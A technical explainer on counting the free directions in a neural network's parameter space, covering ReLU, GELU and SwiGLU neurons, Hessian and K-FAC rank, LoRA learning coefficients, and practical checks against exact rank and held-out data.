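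GELU multiplies a pre-activation p by a number between 0 and 1 that rises smoothly with p, so it has no exact off state. Two neurons can mix freely only if this multiplier is the same for both on every input, which requires their pre-activations to be equal. Their activations are then equal too, so the count for linear dependence already covers most of their freedom. Single neurons also lose their ordinary scaling freedom, because doubling a pre-activation doesn't double the output.

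Neurons whose pre-activations are usually far from zero can still be nearly synchronized, because the multiplier is close to 1 far above zero and close to 0 far below it. If the small network used GELU with the same weights, the mixing that was free under ReLU would raise the behavioral loss by about 0.026t² for small t. Adding t times neuron 2's incoming weights to neuron 1's without changing any outgoing weight would raise it by about 5.9t², more than 200 times as much. Nearly all the error from the mixing comes from inputs on which the pre-activations are only 1 or 2 in size. On inputs where they are 4 or 5 in size, the mixing cancels almost perfectly.

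GELU networks can also have neurons that are nearly dead. If a neuron's pre-activation is always below −4, its activation never exceeds about 0.00013 in magnitude, so its outgoing weights can change a lot without exceeding most tolerances.

Many recent language models use SwiGLU, in which each hidden neuron computes two linear functions of its input, a gate g and a value u. The neuron's activation is u times a smooth function of g that is close to zero when g is very negative and close to g when g is large. Two neurons whose gates open and close on the same inputs are usually not free to mix, because their multipliers vary with the input while the gates are open and generally differ from each other. Matching on-off patterns are therefore not enough by themselves to free weights in these models, as they are with ReLU.

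If the two gates have the same value on every input in the data, any invertible matrix can mix the weights for the two values u, with no condition on signs, as for attention heads. But the gates match this way only if their weights are identical except in directions in which the data has no component, which is a much stricter condition than sharing an on-off pattern.

*ReLU² Wins* (2024) found that the smallest activations in LLaMA-2, which uses SwiGLU, can be set to zero with a negligible effect on performance, up to about 70% of all activations. These can belong to a different set of neurons for every token, so the result doesn't imply that 70% of the neurons are nearly dead. If a neuron were in the set at random 70% of the time, it would have less than a one in a thousand chance of being in it for 20 tokens in a row. A neuron's weights are free only if its activation is negligible on all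 the data. To find such neurons in a SwiGLU model, one would record the largest contribution that each neuron makes to the layer's output over the whole data set, and count the neurons for which this stays below the cutoff for a negligible contribution.

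## Adding up the three sources and checking the total

In the small network, the linear dependence among the inputs frees 3 directions, the unused direction among the pre-activations frees 3, and the two synchronized blocks free 4 and 1. These counts sum to 11, but some directions are counted more than once, so only 8 of the 12 directions in parameter space are free.

We can find the correct number by writing the output in terms of x₁ and x₂. Since the third input is always their sum, the pre-activation of neuron i is $(W_{i1}+W_{i3})x_1 + (W_{i2}+W_{i3})x_2$. Neurons 1 and 2 are on for the same inputs, so when they are on, they add $S_1x_1 + S_2x_2$ to the output, where

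$$S_j = V_1(W_{1j}+W_{13}) + V_2(W_{2j}+W_{23}).$$

Neuron 3 adds $T_1x_1 + T_2x_2$ when it is on, where $T_j = V_3(W_{3j}+W_{33})$. At the original weights, S is (3, 3) and T is (1, −1). As long as no neuron switches on or off, the outputs depend on the 12 weights only through these four numbers.

The data fixes all four. On (0, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 3), only neurons 1 and 2 are on, and the outputs 3 and 9 determine S₁ and S₂. On (0, −1, −1) and (−1, −2, −3), only neuron 3 is on, and the outputs 1 and 1 determine T₁ and T₂. The gradients therefore have rank 4, and 12 − 4 = 8 directions are free.

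### Where the counts overlap

The surplus of 3 comes from the unused direction, which lets us add any three numbers u to the weights of neuron 1 and subtract them from those of neuron 2. Every such u is a combination of (1, 1, −1), (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0).

The linear dependence among the inputs already allows the change with u = (1, 1, −1). The other two choices of u are the incoming weights of neurons 1 and 2, so those changes only mix the two neurons, and the block count already includes that mixing. All three directions from the Jacobian therefore repeat directions already counted.

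The remaining directions, 3 from the activations and 5 from the blocks, don't overlap, because mixing or scaling neurons leaves the weights on the third input at zero, while every direction from the linear dependence changes at least one of those weights.

Three of the 8 free directions are ordinary ReLU scaling, one for each hidden neuron. The other 5 come from the data, as we can see by relaxing the restrictions on the inputs:

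| Inputs | Rank of the gradients | Free directions |
|---|---|---|
| Any three numbers | 9 | 3 |
| Any x₁ and x₂, with their sum as the third input | 6 | 6 |
| The eight inputs in the data | 4 | 8 |

The linear dependence adds three free directions, and the synchronization of neurons 1 and 2 adds two.

Bushnaq and colleagues warn about double counting. Their block formula corrects for low-dimensional activations but not for overlap with the Jacobian count, and that overlap causes the whole surplus here. Leaving out the Jacobian count would give the right total for this network but would miss unused directions that cut across several blocks.

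A network from Grigsby and colleagues shows how large the error can be. It has one input, two hidden neurons and seven parameters, including biases, and computes

$$f(x) = \max\big(0,\ \max(0, 2x-5) + \max(0, 4-x) + 1\big).$$

Grigsby and colleagues use it to illustrate functional dimension, the number of independent ways that small parameter changes can alter the network's function. Here this is 5, the most that the architecture allows. The rank on a particular data set can be lower:

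| Where the inputs lie (at least two in each range) | Rank | Free directions |
|---|---|---|
| Between 2.5 and 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 4 | 4 | 3 |
| In both of these ranges, and above 4 | 5 | 2 |

Between 2.5 and 4, both hidden neurons are on and the network outputs x, so the data fixes only a slope and an intercept. But the Jacobian count gives 2 free directions, the activation count gives 1 and the block formula gives 4. These add up to 7, which would mean that no parameter affects the output, even before we add the extra bias freedom of always-on neurons.

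### Counting what the data fixes

In a network with one hidden layer, we can avoid the overlaps by counting constrained directions instead of free ones. On inputs where a synchronized block is on, it acts as a single matrix, the product of its outgoing and incoming weights. Suppose the activations entering the block span p dimensions on those inputs, and the block feeds q outputs. Let w be the rank of its incoming weights restricted to those p dimensions, and v the rank of its outgoing weights.

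Changing the incoming weights can alter the product in vp independent ways, and changing the outgoing weights can alter it in wq ways. They have vw ways in common, so the block has

$$vp + wq - vw$$

constrained directions. For neurons 1 and 2 of the small network, this is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, and for neuron 3 it is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. The sum is 4, as it should be. The blocks' numbers can be added as long as no block can reproduce another's changes on the data. If one can, the sum is too high.

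A linear network is a single block that is always on. With 100 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and 50 outputs, it has 1,500 weights. If both weight matrices have rank 10, the number of constrained directions is 1,000 + 500 − 100 = 1,400. The other 100 directions are the 10² independent ways to mix the hidden neurons.

In *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, Singh and colleagues (2021) derive the exact rank of the Hessian for linear networks of any depth and treat it as the effective number of parameters. They restrict the theory to linear networks because nonlinearities make the Hessian depend more on the data distribution. Deep ReLU networks have no comparable formula that needs only the ranks of their weight matrices, so one has to compute the rank of the gradients on the data.

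### Directions that are free only one at a time

Even without double counting, the number of zero eigenvalues can be larger than the number of directions that are free together. Take two weights and the loss

$$L = w_1^2\,w_2^2.$$

When both weights are zero, this gives the same cross-shaped set as in the earlier network with output uvx. The effective parameter count is therefore 1, although the Hessian has two zero eigenvalues.

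The count approaches 1 slowly as the tolerance shrinks. If both weights must stay between −1 and 1, the area in which the loss is below ε is

$$V(\varepsilon) = 4\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,(1+\ell), \qquad \ell = \ln\frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}},$$

and the definition of the effective parameter count gives ℓ/(1 + ℓ). This is 0.82 at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 0.90 at ε = 10⁻⁸. A measured value of 0.8 can therefore come from a crossing, even though the limit is a whole number.

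The error can be large for a neuron whose weights have all decayed to zero. Suppose it has 100 incoming and 100 outgoing weights, and the data uses every direction on both sides. The loss then grows with the squared length of the incoming weights times the squared length of the outgoing weights, so all 200 Hessian eigenvalues are zero. But the outputs stay the same only if either the incoming or the outgoing weights remain at zero, so only 100 weights can be free at once, and the effective count is 100. A dead ReLU neuron that stays off under small changes does have 200 free weights.

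The data can also create a crossing. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ferry, Monod and Yano, 2026) gives an example from LoRA, which fine-tunes a network by adding a product BA of two small matrices to a frozen weight matrix. In the example, B is a column of two numbers and A is a row of two numbers, so the update is a 2 × 2 matrix built from four trainable weights. The correct update has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere.

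| Entries of the update that don't affect the outputs | Nonzero Hessian eigenvalues | Effective parameter count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Top right | 2 | 2 |
| Top right and bottom left | 1 | 2 |

In the last case, the bottom right entry is the product of two weights that are both zero at the solution, so it still contributes a term like w₁²w₂² to the loss. Hiding another entry from the data removes a nonzero eigenvalue but doesn't lower the effective count.

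### The exact count for one layer

Within a single layer, one matrix gives the exact first-order count. For a network with one output, the gradient with respect to the layer's weights on input x is the matrix $\Phi(x) = J(x)^T a(x)^T$. If we write its entries as one long vector, vec(Φ), the forward-backward covariance is

$$C = \frac1n\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} \mathrm{vec}\,\Phi(x)\ \mathrm{vec}\,\Phi(x)^T.$$

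The name comes from Ferry and colleagues. C is the layer's part of the matrix M from the behavioral loss, summed over the outputs if there are several. Its zero eigenvalues correspond to the directions that change only this layer and are free to first order.

Ferry and colleagues prove that the rank of C is at most the rank of the activations' Gram matrix G times the rank of the Jacobians' Gram matrix K. Suppose a layer has d inputs and m neurons, with r linear dependences among the activations and s unused directions among the pre-activations. The number of free directions is then at least

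$$md - (d-r)(m-s) = rm + sd - rs.$$

The term rs corrects for the overlap between the two sources. In the hidden layer of the small network, this gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. C has rank 4 there, so the bound is exact.

The output layer has no free directions of its own. The remaining 3 of the network's 8 free directions change both layers at once, as ReLU scaling does, so adding the single-layer counts gives a lower bound on the total number of zero eigenvalues.

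### When the two Gram matrices are enough

C is too large to compute for most layers. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons, it has more than two million rows. If the activations and the Jacobian are statistically independent, C is the Kronecker product of G and K, so one can diagonalize these two small matrices and multiply each eigenvalue of G by each eigenvalue of K to get the eigenvalues of C. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) uses the Kronecker product as an approximation even when the activations and the Jacobian are not independent.

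Under K-FAC, one counts the pairs of eigenvalues whose product is below the cutoff. Each pair counts only once, even if both eigenvalues are small, which avoids double counting. The count can also include directions that the separate counts miss. For example, two eigenvalues of 0.01 are each above a cutoff of 0.001, but their product, 0.0001, is below it.

Independence rarely holds exactly in a ReLU network, since the activations determine which neurons are on, and the Jacobian depends on this. In the small network's hidden layer, K-FAC gives the right number of zeros but distorts the other eigenvalues:

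| | Nonzero eigenvalues | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| K-FAC | 8.87, 2.38, 0.59, 0.16 | 5 |
| Exact | 8.92, 2.54, 0.51, 0.03 | 5 |

K-FAC overestimates the smallest nonzero eigenvalue by a factor of five. At a cutoff of 0.1, the exact matrix gives six free directions and K-FAC gives five.

K-FAC can also get the number of exact zeros wrong. Suppose one neuron is on only for computer code, and one of its input activations is nonzero only for French text. The weight between them has no effect on the network's output for any of the data, because the neuron is off whenever the activation is nonzero. It is still possible that the activations are linearly independent, every neuron affects the output, and no two neurons are synchronized, in which case none of the three counts would include this weight.

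The 2 × 2 example from Ferry and colleagues has the same structure when both off-diagonal entries are invisible. Both Gram matrices have full rank, so K-FAC predicts rank 4 for C, but the actual rank is 2.

This could matter a lot in large language models, because many of their neurons are rarely on. If a ReLU neuron with 768 incoming weights is on for only 50 tokens in a data set, at most 50 combinations of those weights can affect the output to first order, so at least 718 directions are free on that data. This holds even if the activations span all 768 dimensions across the whole data set. More text would probably reduce the number of free directions, and moving the weights far enough could switch the neuron on for other tokens. One can find these directions by computing a separate Gram matrix of the activations for each neuron, using only the inputs on which it is on.

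### What the low-rank adaptation experiments measured

Ferry and colleagues computed forward-backward covariances for several networks. They compared learning coefficients estimated by sampling with a curvature prediction, which assumes that the loss is exactly quadratic. They also compared both with the value that a LoRA update would have if C had no zero eigenvalues. When the LoRA update and the correct update both have rank r, this value corresponds to an effective parameter count of r(m + d − r), which is the number of LoRA weights minus the r² ways to mix the factors A and B.

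A LoRA update can reach only matrices of low rank, so not every zero eigenvalue of C affects it. Ferry and colleagues prove that the learning coefficient is unaffected if no low-rank matrix of the relevant kind lies in the zero directions of C. The zeros from linearly dependent activations and unused pre-activation directions always include outer products of two vectors, which have rank 1, so a LoRA update can reach them. Zeros that come from too few inputs, or from correlation between activations and Jacobians, don't have to include a matrix of low enough rank.

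The first experiment used a ReLU network with random weights, four hidden layers of 12 neurons each and one output. Ferry and colleagues generated 2,000 responses from a known update to one layer and estimated the learning coefficient for that layer. When the fitted and true updates both had rank 2, all the estimates agreed with the curvature prediction and were below the value for a C without zeros, with a larger gap in later layers. When the true update had rank 1 but the fitted one had rank 8, the estimates were far above the curvature prediction, because the unused factors of the update were near zero and created crossings that don't show up in the Hessian.

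In the next experiment, they trained networks to predict the numerical value of handwritten digits in 8 × 8 images, then adapted them to images rotated by 25 degrees. They fitted rank-8 updates to one weight matrix at a time, using 500 rotated images. One network was fully connected, with four hidden layers of 24 neurons. The other was a small two-block transformer that treated each row of pixels as a token.

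| | Fully connected network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum of C | Drops to numerical zero in every layer | Decays over many orders of magnitude |
| Estimates compared with the value for a C without zeros | Far below | Far below |
| Agreement with the curvature prediction | Good except in the first layer | Good except in the first block |

Part of the gap comes from the small sample, because with one output, 500 images can constrain at most 500 directions. For the first layer of the fully connected network, the count without zeros would be 8 × (64 + 24 − 8) = 640, which is above that limit. But the later layers have 24 inputs and 24 neurons each, so their count would be 320, which is below it. The sample size alone can't explain why the estimates for those layers were far below 320.

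The estimates also fell from the first layer to the fourth, which had the lowest learning coefficient and the most zeros in C. The second, third and fourth layers have the same shape and used the same images, so the differences among them come from what the network computes in each. These differences are the study's clearest evidence that the number of free directions depends on the layer.

The last experiment used RoBERTa, a language model with 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 dimensions, to rate how similar two sentences are. Ferry and colleagues fitted rank-8 updates to either the query or the value matrix in each layer, using 512 sentence pairs and a linearized version of the model. With 4,096 inputs, they found that the eigenvalues of C fell faster in deeper layers. The spectra for value matrices were ordered by depth, while those for query matrices were nearly the same in layers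 4 to 12.

The learning coefficients were far below 6,112, the value for a C without zeros, but the small sample alone guarantees this, so the gap is little evidence about the model. Each sentence pair gives a single output, so 512 pairs limit the learning coefficient to 256. For the same reason, 4,096 inputs can give C at most 4,096 nonzero eigenvalues out of 589,824, so more than 99% of them are zero whatever the model has learned. The differences between layers are more informative, because every layer had the same sample size. The curvature prediction did not fully account for the estimates here either, even though the model was linearized. The output still depended on the product of A and B, so crossings were still possible.

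The results describe small changes to the pretrained weights. In the digit networks, the first-order approximation was accurate early in fine-tuning, but by the end, its error in some layers was about as large as the change in the output. A direction that was free at the start of fine-tuning may therefore not be free at the end.

### Multiplying the factors in the theory of dead directions

The work of Shirodkar and Narayanan on dead directions uses the same two Gram matrices. Shirodkar derives how fast the smallest eigenvalue of each shrinks as a direction fades. For the earlier example with four layers and t = 0.1, under the same alignment assumption and K-FAC, the sizes are as follows, apart from constant factors:

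| Layer | Smallest activation eigenvalue | Smallest Jacobian eigenvalue | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 10⁻⁶ |

The same fading direction has a small Jacobian near the input and small activations near the output. At a cutoff of 10⁻³, it can be detected from activations alone only in layers 3 and 4, and from Jacobians alone only in layers 1 and 2. The product of the two is equally small in every layer, so it is a better test for the direction. But this product gives only one eigenvalue per layer, and a full count needs all the pairs.

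It is less clear how well this carries over to trained networks. Shirodkar and Narayanan tested three spectral measures on 14 small linear models whose learning coefficients have exact formulas. The measures' rank correlations with the true values were between 0.89 and 0.98 in absolute value. However, multiplying the number of hidden neurons by the rank of the target gave 0.99, so, as they acknowledge, this test can't show that the theory is right. Their test of counting one to four dead directions is better evidence, because the smallest eigenvalue alone can't give that number.

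The predicted rates were less reliable than the counts. In linear networks trained with ordinary gradient descent, the fitted exponents were not the predicted whole numbers, and some clustered near 1.4. The number of fading directions still followed the true rank deficit. In transformers trained on modular addition with AdamW, the rate predictions failed, although the activation and gradient spectra still tended to shrink together. These results support using the two factors to detect and count dead directions in small models, but not using the exact exponents to calculate an effective parameter count for a large one.

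Shirodkar also gives a counterexample to adding up directions one at a time. Take the loss

$$L = \tfrac12\,(u^2a^2 + u^6)$$

at u = a = 0. Along u alone, the loss grows as the sixth power, which by itself would count as 1/3 of a parameter. Along a alone, the loss is constant, which counts as 0. Adding these gives 1/3, but the effective parameter count is 1. Moving along a makes the loss quadratic in u, and a scan of each axis separately never detects this. In *Measuring Dead Directions*, the rule for combining directions is therefore to add the contributions of independent directions, but to take only the smallest where directions cross.

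### Checking against the exact rank

The easiest check is to compute the rank of all the gradients together in a network small enough to allow it. The number of weights is not the main obstacle, because the matrix of dot products between the gradients has the same rank as M and its size depends only on the number of inputs and outputs. With 1,000 inputs and ten outputs, it has 10,000 rows. Its rank can't exceed 10,000, so this check works only when the true rank is well below that.

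If the three counts add up to more than N minus the rank, they include some directions twice. If they add up to less, either the sample is too small or there is another source of freedom, such as neurons that are on only when some of their inputs are zero. Adding inputs to the sample shows which, because the rank keeps growing only if the sample was too small.

For the small network, all the gradients consist of whole numbers, so rounding can't create false zeros, as it can in a large network.

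### Moving the weights

The rank says nothing about how far the weights can move. To find out, one can change them by increasing distances t along each counted direction, measure the behavioral loss, and do the same for a few random directions as a comparison. How the loss grows points to the kind of error:

| Behavioral loss along the direction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Grows as t² from the start | The direction isn't free, or the cutoff was too high |
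| Grows as t⁴ or faster | Higher-order terms matter, or the free path is curved |
| Stays at zero, then rises | A neuron has switched on or off |
| Stays at zero for each direction but rises for combinations | The directions interact, or a neuron has switched |

A free path that curves can look like a direction that isn't fully free if we only test it along a straight line. In the small network, scaling neuron 1 is free at any distance if we multiply its incoming weights by 1 + t and divide its outgoing weight by the same number. On a straight line, the outgoing weight becomes 1 − t instead, so the neuron's contribution is multiplied by 1 − t² and the behavioral loss is 5.75t⁴. Shirodkar warns that curved symmetries can be mistaken for higher-order directions in this way. We can tell them apart by holding the step fixed and making small adjustments to the other weights to reduce the behavioral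 loss. If the loss returns to zero, there is a free path.

Testing combinations is important because testing directions one at a time doesn't reveal crossings. One can draw random combinations of all the counted directions, again adjusting the other weights to allow for curved paths. If the loss stays at zero for small steps along every combination, the directions are free together.

When the freedom is exact, the effective parameter count is at least the rank of M, because each nonzero eigenvalue constrains one direction. If F directions are free together, the count is at most N − F, because the loss rises no faster than the square of the distance from the free surface. In the small network, both limits are 4. At the crossing in w₁²w₂², the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 1, so the Hessian alone doesn't determine the count.

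### Estimating the learning coefficient

When the two limits differ, sampling can help decide between them. For the small network, the estimate should be close to 2, half the effective parameter count. An estimate above half the rank of M suggests crossings or higher-order terms, as in Ferry and colleagues' experiment with excess rank. An estimate below half the rank means that the sampler is treating weak constraints as free or hasn't run long enough, since exact freedom can't produce an estimate that low.

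One should also repeat the estimate at several inverse temperatures. Ferry and colleagues ran their sampler at 12 and fitted a curve, rather than a straight line, to the average loss near the target temperature. They treated disagreement between fits as an additional source of error. If the estimate changes steadily with temperature, there may be a different effective parameter count for each tolerance rather than a single one.

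The computation required limits how often one can do this. Shirodkar and Narayanan used 4,400 forward and backward passes per network, and cite recommendations of 10,000 to a million. They also tuned the sampler on models whose true learning coefficients they knew. An ordinary trained network's true coefficient is unknown, but one can instead tune the sampler on a small network with a known count and the same kinds of degeneracy.

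### Testing on new data

The last check is to find the free directions using one part of the data, then move the parameters along them and see whether the outputs change on another part. If the outputs change on new inputs of the same kind, the original sample was too small to give a reliable count. The check should cover the largest changes as well as the average, since a direction may affect the outputs only for rare inputs.

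The small network fails this test on the input (1, −1, 0), where neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off. Mixing neuron 2 into neuron 1 up to t = 1 leaves all eight outputs in the data unchanged, but it changes the output on this input from 3 to 2. Adding this input to the data raises the rank of the gradients from 4 to 5. The linear dependence still holds, because the third coordinate is the sum of the other two, so the synchronized neurons appear to cause the failure.

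If a direction stays free on held-out data but not on random inputs, its freedom comes from the data. If it also stays free on random inputs, its freedom may come from the architecture or from this particular setting of the weights. Repeating the test at other weight settings can distinguish these two sources, because a symmetry of the architecture holds at every setting.
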